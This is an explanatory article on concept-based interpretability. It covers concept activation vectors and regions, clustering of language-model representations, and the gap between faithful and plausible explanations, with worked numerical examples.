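# Explaining model predictions with predefined concept clusters in latent space

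## Hidden representations, concepts and clusters

Concept-based explanation is a branch of interpretability research, which studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Its methods explain a prediction using properties that people recognise, such as stripes in a photograph or hostility in a comment, whereas older methods point to single pixels or words. Most concept-based methods work on the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. Inputs with something in common tend to produce similar numbers, so they form groups. If researchers define these groups beforehand and know what each one contains, they can explain a new prediction by finding the group the new input falls into.

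### Layers, representations and latent space

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and the list it produces when the network processes an input is that input's representation at that layer. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) calls the vector space of a layer's output the latent space. If the layer produces 768 numbers, every representation is a point in a 768-dimensional space, where distances between points work much as they do on a map.

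To explain a prediction through such a space, one cuts the network in two. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, write the model as

f(x) = l(g(x)),

where x is the input, g stands for all the layers up to the cut, h = g(x) is the representation, and l stands for the layers that turn h into an output. The cut can come after any layer, so one network has many latent spaces, and a property that stands out in one of them may be faint in another. Since l receives only h, anything in the input that affects the prediction has to pass through the representation. That is the reason for looking there.

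Much of this research uses BERT, a language model whose input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The smaller version has 12 layers, and each layer produces one vector of 768 numbers for every token. The vector depends on the surrounding words as well as on the token itself. In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) collected 1,000 Wikipedia sentences containing a given word and plotted the word's representation in each. For "die" they found well-separated clusters for three meanings. Within one cluster, the points were also roughly ordered by how many people died.

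A two-dimensional picture of a 768-dimensional space can mislead, so they added a numerical test. They averaged the representations for each word sense in a labelled training corpus, then gave each new occurrence of a word the sense with the nearest average. This rule reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100) of 71.1, against 64.8 for always picking the most common sense. So position in latent space carries meaning, though the rule still makes many mistakes.

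### What a list of important words leaves out

Attribution methods, the usual way to explain a single prediction, score each word or pixel by its contribution to the output and show the reader the highest scores. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024) argues that a word on its own gives too little information. Its example is "trump", which can be a verb, a family name or part of the name of a tower.

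A BERT classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative uses a special token to represent the whole sentence, and l computes the label from that token's final representation. Suppose one review contains the sentence "the jokes trump the thin plot" and another "the chase ends at Trump Tower". If an attribution method ranks "trump" highest in both, the reader gets the same explanation twice, although the word has a different role, and very likely a different representation, in each. Training examples close to the first representation might be verbs such as "beat" and "outdo", and those close to the second might be names of buildings. Readers can use these neighbours to see how the network represented "trump" in each review, which they can't see from a word score alone.

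*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) tested whether saliency maps, which highlight the pixels with high attribution scores, show people what a network relies on. The researchers trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions inside the images. The captions were more reliable for some networks than for others. Testing the networks on pictures without captions showed roughly whether each relied on the object or the text. Fifty people then looked at saliency maps and judged how much the picture and the caption had mattered. They identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

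The experiment shows that a reader can see where a network's output is sensitive and still not know which property of that region affected the output. It tested only two kinds of saliency map on three classes of object, so it does not show that saliency maps fail in general.

### Concepts and the shapes they take

The field has no single definition of a concept. Schwalbe counts any notion that natural language can describe. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022) defines a concept as a group of words with a recognisable relation, which may be as shallow as a shared prefix or as specific as being names of ice-hockey teams. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) sets three requirements instead of a precise definition. Examples of a concept should mean something to people, they should resemble each other more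 than they resemble examples of other concepts, and the concept should matter to the prediction. All of these uses fit a broad reading of a concept as a property or category that a person can recognise.

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, formalize this. They define a concept as a function c that gives every input x a number between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). A second function, e, estimates this number from the input's representation g(x), and it succeeds to the extent that e(g(x)) is close to c(x). Methods differ mainly in the form they assume for e.

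The simplest shape for a concept is a direction in latent space. A concept activation vector (CAV) is a vector w that points from examples without the concept towards examples with it, and e(h) = 1 whenever w · h + b > 0 for some constant b. The flat boundary w · h + b = 0 splits latent space in two, with the concept on one side.

Crabbé and van der Schaar doubt that a flat boundary can always separate examples of a concept from other examples in latent space. They consider a classifier for tigers, lions, cows and zebras. The network is trained to separate the four animals, which doesn't require a flat boundary between striped animals and plain ones. If the four classes lie at the corners of a square, with tigers diagonally opposite zebras, a straight line can separate any one animal from the rest, but no straight line can separate the striped animals from the plain ones. They propose using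 a concept activation region (CAR) instead, the part of latent space where examples of the concept predominate. A CAR can have a curved boundary and consist of several separate pieces. A concept activation vector (CAV) is the special case in which the boundary is flat.

A clustering algorithm sorts many representations into K groups based on the data, without starting from a concept. Each group has a centre, usually the average of its members. In the simplest version, a new representation h belongs to cluster k if centre k is the nearest, so every input belongs to exactly one cluster. CAVs and CARs do not have this restriction, so a photograph can be assigned stripes, grass and water at once, or none of the concepts on the user's list.

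*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) fitted between about 1,000 and 32,000 regions to the latent spaces of two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, using 100 million representations for each fit. Each region had a centre and ten directions along which its members varied. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "in" across different contexts, and others covered a broad theme such as films. Gemma's regions tended to correspond to particular words, while Llama's more often corresponded to topics.

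Neighbouring regions often had related meanings, and a broad concept such as emotion spanned several of them. A cluster can therefore make sense without corresponding to a single human concept.

### Where the methods came from

Work on concept clusters began with CAVs, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2017 to test concepts chosen by a user. The user could collect a few dozen pictures of, say, striped things and measure how strongly a network's "zebra" score responded to stripes. Ghorbani and colleagues noted that the user has to think of a concept and find examples of it, and may never think of the one that matters. Their method, ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), takes 50 images of a class and cuts each into segments at three levels of detail to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It runs the segments through the network, clusters them by distance in latent space, discards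 outliers, and scores each cluster with Kim and colleagues' test. In 2022, Dalvi and colleagues applied clustering to language by grouping BERT's representations of words in news text. Some clusters made finer distinctions than part-of-speech tags. For example, a tagger puts decimal numbers in one category, but the clusters separated percentages from sums of money. In 2024, Yu, Dalvi and colleagues used such clusters to explain individual predictions with a method called LACOAT (latent concept attribution).

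### Two senses of "predefined"

Because of this history, the word "predefined" has two uses. In one, it describes a human-defined concept, which someone chose and gave a name, examples or labels before examining the model. Dalvi and colleagues use it this way for categories that linguists had drawn up long before BERT, such as parts of speech, and contrast them with the latent concepts that clustering finds. Schwalbe likewise distinguishes concepts that people predefine with sample data from concepts that an algorithm mines from latent space.

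"Predefined" can also refer to timing. LACOAT clusters the representations of the training data once, then maps the representations of the most important tokens in each new sentence to those existing clusters. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) replaces this clustering with a codebook, a list of vectors that a small additional network learns from the training representations. The method freezes the codebook after training and assigns each new representation to its nearest entry. Groups like these are fixed clusters, and they are predefined because they exist before the prediction they explain, even if nobody has named them yet.

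A fixed cluster can thus be both discovered and predefined, because it was made without concept labels and new input can't change it. In the word-sense test on BERT, by contrast, people had labelled the senses, and the averages also stayed fixed as new words came in.

With human-defined concepts, researchers can only answer the questions they thought to ask, and Dalvi and colleagues warn that the choice of concepts lets human bias into the interpretation. Fixed clusters avoid that bias but are limited by the training data. A nearest-centre rule will assign a cluster even to an input unlike anything in the training set, and the resulting explanation will look no different from a good one.

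### Explaining one prediction or a whole class

Explanations also differ in scope. Ghorbani and colleagues call an explanation local if it concerns one data point, and global if it concerns a class, a set of examples or the entire model. Kim and colleagues' score is global because it measures the share of a class's images for which a small step in the concept's direction raises the network's score for that class. If stripes have a score of 0.8 for "zebra", such a step raises the zebra score for four out of five zebra images. This is useful for auditing the network, but it doesn't show whether the step raises the score for a particular image.

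LACOAT gives local explanations, but it uses the same clusters for all inputs. A cluster can appear in the explanations of thousands of predictions, so a reader who has worked out what it contains can reuse that knowledge. Saliency maps don't allow this, because each one has to be interpreted separately.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can make sense and still be wrong about the network. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) therefore distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the program's actual grounds. If the explanation is unfaithful,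 its persuasiveness makes it more harmful.

They also argue that people's judgments cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who could judge that would already understand the model. Improvements in users' decisions are also weak evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking explanations and make fewer mistakes, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works.

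ACE illustrates why both qualities need checking. In one test, 30 people picked the odd one out of six images. They were right 99% of the time with ACE's clusters and 97% of the time with concepts that people had labelled by hand. People therefore found the clusters coherent, which is evidence of plausibility. A separate experiment tested whether the network depended on them. When the researchers removed the five highest-scoring concepts from images that the network had classified correctly, it misclassified more than 80% of them. The highest-scoring concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Few people would have offered that explanation, but 48 of the 50 training images that the researchers inspected contained a jersey.

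Clusters of words or sentences are hard to interpret, so LACOAT has a language model write a short summary of them. This adds a further risk, because the summary may read well regardless of the cluster's role in the prediction. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), fluent and persuasive explanations can miss the computations that influenced an output, and how to validate faithfulness remains an open problem. Yu, Dalvi and colleagues ask people whether the explanations help, and separately measure faithfulness by removing a cluster's vector from the representation.

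Whether an explanation counts as faithful depends on the test. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. A review might contain both "superb" and "wonderful", while the explanation of its "positive" classification cites only "superb". The explanation passes a test of sufficiency if the classifier still returns "positive" when "superb" is the only word left. But if the classifier also returns "positive" after "superb" is deleted, the explanation fails a test of whether the prediction needed that word. The paper studies explanations made of input features, but concepts can have substitutes too. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, and would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model,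 task or kind of input.

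## Concepts defined by human examples

CAVs and CARs both let people define a concept by giving examples of it. Both methods work on a trained network, so people don't have to choose the concepts before training, as they do for a model with a built-in concept layer.

### From examples to a direction

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a classifier of animal photos relies on stripes. The analyst collects photos of striped things as positive examples and random photos as negative examples. The photos don't have to come from the network's training data, and 30 images from a search engine were enough for some of the concepts that Kim and colleagues tested. The analyst then fits a linear classifier to the photos' representations h at one layer of the network, which gives the boundary w · h + b = 0. The vector w is perpendicular to this boundary and points to the striped side. It is the concept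 activation vector (CAV) for stripes at that layer.

The classifier uses any difference between the two sets, including differences the analyst did not consider. When Kim and colleagues built a CAV from pictures of chief executives and used it to rank pictures of stripes, the three highest-ranked pictures were pinstripes. The negative examples matter as much as the positive ones. Striped photos give a direction for stripes in general when the negatives are random photos, but a direction for what distinguishes stripes from other textures when the negatives are dotted and meshed textures.

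Crabbé and van der Schaar tested whether a film-review classifier represents positive adjectives, using 90 sentences that contained one and, from a poetry collection, 90 that did not. Their concept classifier was right on 87% of 60 new sentences, but some of that accuracy may come from distinguishing poetry from other writing.

### From a direction to a score

A CAV shows where a concept lies in latent space. To connect it with the output, let l_k(h) be the network's score for class k. The sensitivity of that score to the concept, for one input x, is

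S(x) = w · ∇l_k(g(x)).

The gradient ∇l_k lists how fast the class score rises as each number in the representation increases. Its dot product with w is how fast the score rises as the representation moves towards the concept. If w = (0.8, 0.6) and the gradient for one zebra photo is (0.5, −0.2), then S = 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.28, so a small step towards stripes raises the zebra score for that photo.

Kim and colleagues compute a TCAV score (from "testing with concept activation vectors") for a whole class, which is the share of the class's inputs for which S is above 0. A photo with a sensitivity of 0.02 therefore counts as much as one with 0.31. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) replaces this all-or-nothing count with a gradual one, in which an input with a sensitivity near 0 counts as about half an input.

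Any two sets of photos produce a CAV, even random ones. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with new random negatives, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. Scores can still vary from run to run, and papers such as *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) study this problem.

The method found that red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras in two widely used image classifiers. It also found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", though nobody had trained the networks to recognise gender. In a medical test, a network that graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 was sensitive, at grade 1, to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2. This disagreement with doctors was useful because it gave a plausible explanation for why the network often mistook grade 1 for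 grade 2.

The best evidence for TCAV comes from the networks trained on captioned pictures, because its scores could be checked against what those networks used. Kim and colleagues estimated what each network relied on from its accuracy on pictures without captions. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the object, and the TCAV score for the object was high. For cucumbers, both that score and the accuracy rose as the captions became less reliable. The comparison covers only a few networks and classes.

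The vector w may be the wrong direction for the step, because the direction that best separates two sets of examples need not be the direction in which the concept moves a representation. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, call the first a decoding direction, because it is used to read the concept from a representation, and the second an encoding direction.

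The direction a classifier uses to detect a concept can differ from the direction in which adding the concept moves the representation. For example, let s be the amount of stripes in a photo and n its brightness, and let the representation be h = (s + n, n). Subtracting the second number from the first recovers s exactly, so a good classifier has w = (1, −1). But adding stripes moves the representation along (1, 0). If the class score depends only on brightness, with gradient (0, 1), then the sensitivity S is −1. This wrongly implies that stripes lower the score, when they have no effect on it. One remedy is to replace w with the average representation of the positive examples minus that of the negative examples. If average brightness is the same in both sets, this difference points along (1, 0) and gives the correct sensitivity of 0.

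### Striped animals at opposite corners

Both kinds of direction assume that a concept has one direction. The example of the tiger, lion, cow and zebra shows what happens when it doesn't. Put the four classes at these points in a two-dimensional latent space:

tiger (1, 1), zebra (−1, −1), lion (1, −1), cow (−1, 1).

A straight line can separate any one class from the other three. The line h₁ + h₂ = 1 separates tigers, since the sum is 2 for tigers, 0 for lions and cows, and −2 for zebras. By symmetry, the same is possible for each of the other classes, so a final layer with linear boundaries can classify all four animals without error.

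Suppose some line had the striped animals on its positive side. Then w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 for tigers and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0 for zebras, and adding the two gives b > 0. Lions and cows would be on the negative side, so w₁ − w₂ + b < 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, and adding these gives b < 0. Since b can't be both positive and negative, there is no such line.

A linear classifier still returns a vector in this situation, but it can classify at most three of the four animals correctly. It can do so, for instance, with the line that separates the tigers from the rest, whose CAV is (1, 1). If the zebra score rises towards the zebras' corner, with gradient (−1, −1), then S = −2 for every zebra. The TCAV score for stripes is therefore 0, as if stripes counted against being a zebra. The difference of averages gives no direction at all, because the striped animals and the plain ones both average (0, 0).

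A network may have learned a concept even when a linear classifier separates its examples poorly. In the four-animal space, for example, striped and plain animals occupy different places, and a curved boundary could tell them apart. Yet people often take poor separation as a sign that the network lacks the concept. *FastCAV* (2025), which speeds up the computation of CAVs, follows Kim and colleagues in concluding that the network has not sufficiently learned it.

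Something like this invented example seems to occur in a trained network. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence that networks represent concepts as directions, including the case of a language model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers could tell black stones from white ones in its representations with only 62–75% accuracy, but could tell the current player's stones from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. The four-animal layout suggests a reason. A black stone is "mine" on black's turn and "yours" on white's turn. If one axis records whether a stone belongs to the player about to move and the other records whose turn it is, the black stones lie at opposite corners, like the tigers and zebras.

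Other concepts have shapes that a single direction cannot represent. According to Lee and colleagues, researchers have found the days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers in a spiral. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) tested ordered attributes in text-to-image models. For every attribute, the average representations of the intermediate values lay well off the straight line between the two extremes.

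Flat boundaries still work for many concepts. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) notes that linear classifiers can separate classes in many modern models, but that this does not guarantee a consistent direction for changing one value into another. A CAV that detects a concept well may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of adding that concept.

### Regions instead of directions

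Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the flat boundary with a weaker requirement, which they call concept smoothness. Latent space must be divisible into two parts, one where positive examples greatly outnumber negative ones and one where the reverse is true. Nearby points in a densely populated area must fall in the same part. The mostly positive part is the concept's CAR.

Closeness needs a measure. A kernel κ(h, h′) is a function that grows as two representations get closer. With N positive and N negative examples, the concept density at a point h is the average closeness to the positive examples minus the average closeness to the negative ones:

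ρ(h) = (1/N) Σ κ(h, positive example) − (1/N) Σ κ(h, negative example).

Take κ = exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two points, and let each animal supply one example. The squared distance from the tiger is 0 to itself, 8 to the zebra, and 4 to the lion and the cow. The density of stripes at the tiger is therefore

ρ = ½(1 + e⁻⁴) − ½(e⁻² + e⁻²) = ½(1 + 0.018) − ½(0.135 + 0.135) ≈ 0.37.

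At the lion, the two halves swap and the density is about −0.37. The sum is positive exactly where h₁ and h₂ have the same sign, so the region for stripes consists of two opposite quarters of the plane, one around the tiger and one around the zebra.

A density near 0 can mean that positive and negative examples balance, as they do at the centre of the square, or that the point is far from all of them. The point (5, 5) is far from every example, and its density is positive but tiny. A rule that uses only the sign would still classify it as striped.

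Computing the density requires comparing each new input with every example. For the yes-or-no decision, Crabbé and van der Schaar use a support vector classifier, which gives each example a weight, sets many of the weights to 0, and adds up the weighted kernel values of the rest. They recommend choosing the kernel by its accuracy on new examples. On handwritten digits, one kernel classified every training example correctly but did worse on new ones than the Gaussian kernel, which has the form used above. Accuracy levelled off at about 200 examples per set, so a reliable region may need more examples than a CAV, for which 30 images were sometimes enough.

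The TCAR score is the share of a class's inputs whose representations lie in the concept's region. For the stripes concept, the score is 1 for tigers and zebras and 0 for lions and cows, as a person would expect.

Rotating the whole latent space and adding the reverse rotation at the start of l leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so its explanations should not change either. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that CAR explanations don't change, provided the kernel depends only on distance. The density is a sum of kernel values, and fitting the classifier uses the representations only through kernel values, so any change that preserves all distances (an isometry) leaves both the same.

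The guarantee does not cover stretching. Tripling the horizontal axis and undoing this inside l also leaves the outputs unchanged, but the density at the tiger rises from 0.37 to 0.43. Explanations based on distance depend on the scale of each axis, which the network's outputs do not determine.

Later researchers have used CARs for other purposes. *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (2025) uses them as one of four ways to represent a concept when adding concept information to a network's training. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) looked for such regions in the image generator Stable Diffusion, using ten concepts and 50 prompt templates that differed only in the concept word. Prompts with the same word formed clusters. The clusters for horse, pony and donkey were close together, and the one for castle was far from the animals. The closeness of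 related concepts is more informative than the clustering itself, since prompts that share a word could cluster because of the word alone.

### Digits, heartbeats and birds

Crabbé and van der Schaar compared the two methods on three networks. One recognised handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, another classified heartbeats as normal or abnormal, and the largest identified 200 species of bird. People had labelled the concepts, which included loops and curves for the digits, four types of abnormal beat, and 112 visible attributes of the birds, such as wing colour. For each concept, the researchers fitted a linear classifier and a kernel classifier to 200 positive and 200 negative examples, then tested both on 100 new examples.

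The kernel classifiers were more accurate, especially in the later layers. The researchers attribute this to the number of dimensions, because a flat boundary has more room to separate two sets in a large space and later layers tend to be smaller. The digit network is an extreme case, since its last hidden layer has only five numbers to represent ten digits. With a different bird classifier, ResNet-50, the kernel classifiers were only slightly more accurate, at 89% compared with 87% for the linear ones. Opposite corners can therefore occur, but the accuracy lost by using a flat boundary varies greatly from network to network.

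They then computed TCAV and TCAR scores at the last hidden layer for each class-concept pair and compared both scores with the share of examples in that class that people had labelled as showing the concept. The table gives the correlations.

| Network | Concepts | TCAR and true frequency | TCAV and true frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 4 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 112 | 0.86 | 0.52 |

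The TCAR scores were also robust. Replacing the backgrounds of the bird photos with random scenes lowered the correlation only from 0.86 to 0.82.

### Why frequency is a generous yardstick

These figures show that kernel classifiers are good at detecting whether a concept is present, but not that the network uses the concept. TCAR estimates how often a concept occurs in a class, so comparing it with the true frequency tests it on the quantity it estimates. TCAV instead estimates how the class score responds to a step in latent space.

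TCAR depends on g and the concept examples, but not on l. Replacing l with a function that returns "crow" for every photo would leave all the TCAR scores unchanged. For the digits, the digit itself also determines whether each concept is present. Every 8, for example, counts as having a loop. A kernel classifier can therefore recognise loops using any network that keeps the ten digits apart, even if the network does not represent loops as a separate property.

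Crabbé and van der Schaar count it as an error that TCAV linked yellow wings to American crows, which are black. The link could still be true of the network. They define l_k as the probability of class k, which rises when the other classes become less likely overall. A step towards yellow could therefore raise the probability of "crow" by making another black bird less likely, and in that case TCAV's result would be correct.

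Later work adds a reason for caution about the layer used in the 2022 comparison. Many networks compute their raw class scores from the last hidden layer with a linear function, l_k(h) = a · h + c. The gradient then equals a for every input, so S is also the same for every input. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) prove in *E-TCAV* that the TCAV score must therefore be exactly 0 or 1. They use this to save computation by replacing a separate gradient for each image with a single dot product, and they report that scores from the few preceding layers usually agree with the result. A score limited to 0 and 1 would be poorly suited to predicting that 30% of a class has some attribute. The theorem doesn't apply directly to the 2022 comparison, because probabilities are not linear in h, but it shows how much a TCAV score can depend on where and how one computes it.

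Schnoor and colleagues use the accuracy of the concept classifier to indicate whether the network encodes the concept, and the sensitivity to indicate whether the prediction uses it. By that division, TCAR addresses the first question. The region method can also address the second, because the gradient of the density, ∇ρ, acts as a CAV that varies from point to point. In the four-animal space, ∇ρ can point towards the tigers near one corner and towards the zebras near the other. Crabbé and van der Schaar define the sensitivity ∇ρ(h) · ∇l_k(h) in an appendix, and this measure does involve l. The correlations in the table, however, are for TCAR.

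Shafran and colleagues find regions in two language models by clustering, without concept labels. They test more directly whether the models use these regions, by moving a representation part of the way towards a region's centre and checking how the model's text changes. In most settings, this steered the text better than using directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each representation as a sum of a few learned directions.

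### Prostate cancer grades

Crabbé and van der Schaar also tested whether a network had learned an existing medical concept on its own. Their data covered 171,942 American men with prostate cancer that had not spread. The network's inputs were each patient's age, a blood test result, the clinical stage of the tumour and two Gleason scores, which pathologists assign to tumour tissue. It predicted whether the patient had died of the disease. Doctors combine the two Gleason scores into a grade from 1 to 5. Scores of 3 and 4, in that order, make grade 2, while 4 and 3 make grade 3. The network was not given this grade.

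For each grade, the researchers fitted a classifier to the last hidden layer, using 250 patients with that grade and 250 without it. The classifiers were 90–100% accurate on new patients. TCAR scores linked higher grades to higher mortality, and the Gleason scores were the most important inputs for recognising a grade.

The network's last hidden layer retains enough information to recover the grades, and the researchers conclude that the network implicitly identifies them. But the grade is a simple function of two of the inputs, so a classifier might recover it from any layer that passes those inputs along. Fitting the same classifiers to the raw inputs, or to the activations of an untrained network, would show how much training contributed. The classifiers used a linear kernel, which gives a flat boundary, so recovering the grades did not require curved regions.

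### Human concepts and discovered clusters on the same network

In all of these experiments, people chose the concepts and tested whether the network's representations matched them. *In Search of Meaning*, a short pilot study from 2025, applied the same test to clusters found by an algorithm. Bíla and Farkaš trained image classifiers on MNIST and fitted kernel classifiers for four human-defined concepts at each layer of a three-layer network. They then clustered each layer's representations, without fixing the number of clusters in advance, and fitted the same kind of classifier to recognise membership of each cluster.

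The classifiers for clusters were more accurate on average than those for human-defined concepts, and both kinds were more accurate in layers closer to the output. Bíla and Farkaš attribute the gap to the fact that a cluster contains points that lie close together in latent space, whereas the examples of a human concept may be scattered across it.

The clustering algorithm and the kernel classifier both group points by distance, so the classifier is almost certain to recognise clusters accurately, even ones that no person could interpret. A human-defined concept can fail this test, because people labelled its examples without reference to the network's distances. High accuracy on a human-defined concept, unlike high accuracy on a cluster, is therefore evidence that the network arranges its representations partly by distinctions that people would make.

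## Finding clusters in a network's representations

Clustering needs no labelled examples of a concept, but the concepts it finds depend on choices such as the layer, the words, the algorithm and the number of clusters.

### From text to vectors

Most of this work follows the procedure that Dalvi and colleagues used on BERT. They ran 250,000 sentences of news text, about 5 million tokens, through the network and recorded a vector for each word at every layer. When BERT split a word into pieces, they averaged the vectors of the pieces. They then clustered the vectors from each layer separately.

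Many clusters in the lowest layers grouped words that shared a string of letters, while clusters in the middle and upper layers more often matched grammatical categories. Researchers usually use the last layer to explain a prediction, because it is closest to the output and tends to reflect the task.

Five million vectors were too many for the algorithm, so Dalvi and colleagues dropped words that occurred only once, function words such as "the", and words that occurred more than ten times, which left about 210,000 tokens. For VQLC, the 2026 codebook method, Yu and colleagues dropped words with fewer than five occurrences and kept 20 random occurrences of each remaining word. Without such a cap, a word like "film" could fill several clusters by itself in a collection of film reviews. Yu and colleagues kept every occurrence of the token that represents a whole sentence. LACOAT treats this token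 as another word, so their clusters contain words, sentences or both.

Filtering out rare and very frequent words can reduce the number of concepts that clusters recover. Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024) measured this effect on one layer of the language model Llama-2-7B in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*. They counted a part-of-speech tag as recovered if at least 95% of the words in some cluster carried it. The clusters recovered 56% of the tags with all the data, but only 29% after the filter removed words that occurred fewer than 5 or more than 1,000 times, which halved the data. Some of that loss was unavoidable, since a tag such as "determiner" covers mostly very frequent words and nearly disappears with them, but a reader of the clusters would not know that the filter had removed it.

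The clusters also depend on which token's vector is used. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) compared several ways of extracting a vector for a text. Clusters matched human emotion labels best when the researchers added a prompt about emotion and took the vector at the final token.

After clustering, researchers store each cluster's members, along with their sentences, and the mean of the members' vectors. The members help people name the cluster, and the mean gives it a location in latent space.

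### Merging the cheapest pair

Dalvi and colleagues used agglomerative hierarchical clustering, which starts with every vector in a cluster of its own and merges two clusters at a time. Ward's criterion determines which two. It measures the spread of a cluster as the sum of squared distances between its members and their mean, and picks the merger that adds least to the total spread. For clusters with n₁ and n₂ members whose means lie a distance d apart, the merger adds

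cost = (n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)) × d².

Suppose one group has 4 members, another has 6, and their means are 3 apart. Merging them increases the sum of squared distances to the group means by (24/10) × 9 = 21.6. Merging two single points at distance 5 increases it by only (1/2) × 25 = 12.5, since each point is 2.5 from the midpoint and 2.5² + 2.5² = 12.5. The two points therefore merge first, although they are farther apart.

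The factor in front of d² grows with the size of the clusters. It is 0.5 for two single points and 50 for two clusters of 100 points each. Two single points 5 units apart therefore give the same product, 12.5, as two clusters of 100 whose means are 0.5 units apart. As a result, large clusters stay separate unless their means nearly coincide, while isolated points join each other early. A small cluster may contain words with little in common except that they were far from everything else.

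Each merger reduces the number of clusters by one, so going from 210,000 words to 1,000 clusters takes 209,000 mergers. The mergers form a tree. In BERT's tree, the cluster of percentages and the cluster of sums of money were siblings, so stopping at slightly fewer clusters could have merged them into a single cluster of decimal numbers.

Another merging rule, average linkage, merges the two clusters with the smallest average distance between their members. *Latent Cluster Analysis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applied it to GR00T N1.5, a model that controls robots, and noted that no single distance measure suits all of the model's layers.

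### How many clusters

Researchers have to choose K, the number of clusters. Dalvi and colleagues chose 1,000 after trying other values. With too few clusters, many contained more than 1,000 tokens and mixed several concepts, while with too many, a large number contained fewer than five different words. Using too many clusters can also split a concept, so that two similar inputs get different explanations. Hawasly and colleagues used 600 clusters, and both LACOAT and VQLC use 400.

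Dalvi and colleagues found that two of the most common automatic rules for choosing K, the elbow and the silhouette, are unreliable. The elbow rule plots the total spread within clusters against K. The spread falls as K rises, reaching 0 when every vector has its own cluster, so the rule picks the K at the bend, where adding more clusters stops reducing the spread by much. The silhouette rule gives each vector a score of (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, where a is its average distance to its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. It picks the K with the highest average score.

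*SemiAdapt-Instruct* (2026) shows how weak such evidence can be. It clusters vectors for whole instructions from a training set. The elbow was at K = 17, and the silhouette was also highest there among the values from 14 to 20, while a third measure was best at 14. But the silhouette at 17 was only 0.029 on a scale that runs up to 1. A point with that score is 3% farther from the nearest other cluster than from its own. The rules can select the best K in a range even when the data hardly form clusters.

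K can also be chosen by its effect on explanations. Yu and colleagues removed the assigned VQLC concept from a news classifier's representations and counted how often the predicted topic changed. The topic changed in 82% of cases with 200 concepts, 88% with 400 and 79% with 800. These results favour 400, but they come from only one model on one dataset.

The effect of K, the number of clusters, can depend on the model. When Shafran and colleagues raised the number of regions, most of Gemma's regions became narrow, but most of Llama's stayed broad. *To Word Senses and Beyond* (2024) avoids fixing K by merging clusters only up to a chosen distance. The number of clusters then depends on the data, though the researcher still has to choose the distance.

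### Pairwise distances and k-means

Hierarchical clustering compares every vector with every other. N vectors form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the data roughly quadruples the number of distances. For 200,000 vectors, the roughly 20 billion distances take up 160 GB at 8 bytes each. The vectors themselves take up only 0.6 GB if each has 768 numbers of 4 bytes. Dalvi and colleagues estimated the total memory at about 400 GB.

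K-means avoids comparing every pair of vectors. It starts with K centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the centres stop moving. With 200,000 vectors and 1,000 centres, each round requires computing 200 million distances, a hundredth of the number of pairs, and they don't all have to be held in memory at once. The result depends on the starting centres, so Hawasly and colleagues ran the algorithm ten times from different starts.

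They compared the two algorithms on a BERT model that they had trained to predict parts of speech. Hierarchical clustering of 245,000 words took almost 14 hours and 450 GB, while k-means clustered 906,000 words in 9 hours with 13.6 GB. K-means also produced better clusters by their measure, the share of clusters that matched a part-of-speech tag. On the same 245,000 words, 60% of the k-means clusters matched a tag, compared with 48% of the hierarchical ones. With all 906,000 words, k-means reached 68%.

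They also tried a compromise, the leaders algorithm. It first groups vectors that lie within a set distance of each other, then clusters the groups' centres hierarchically. It could also use all 906,000 words, and 62% of its clusters matched a tag. But its second stage still compares every pair of centres, and it used 421 GB.

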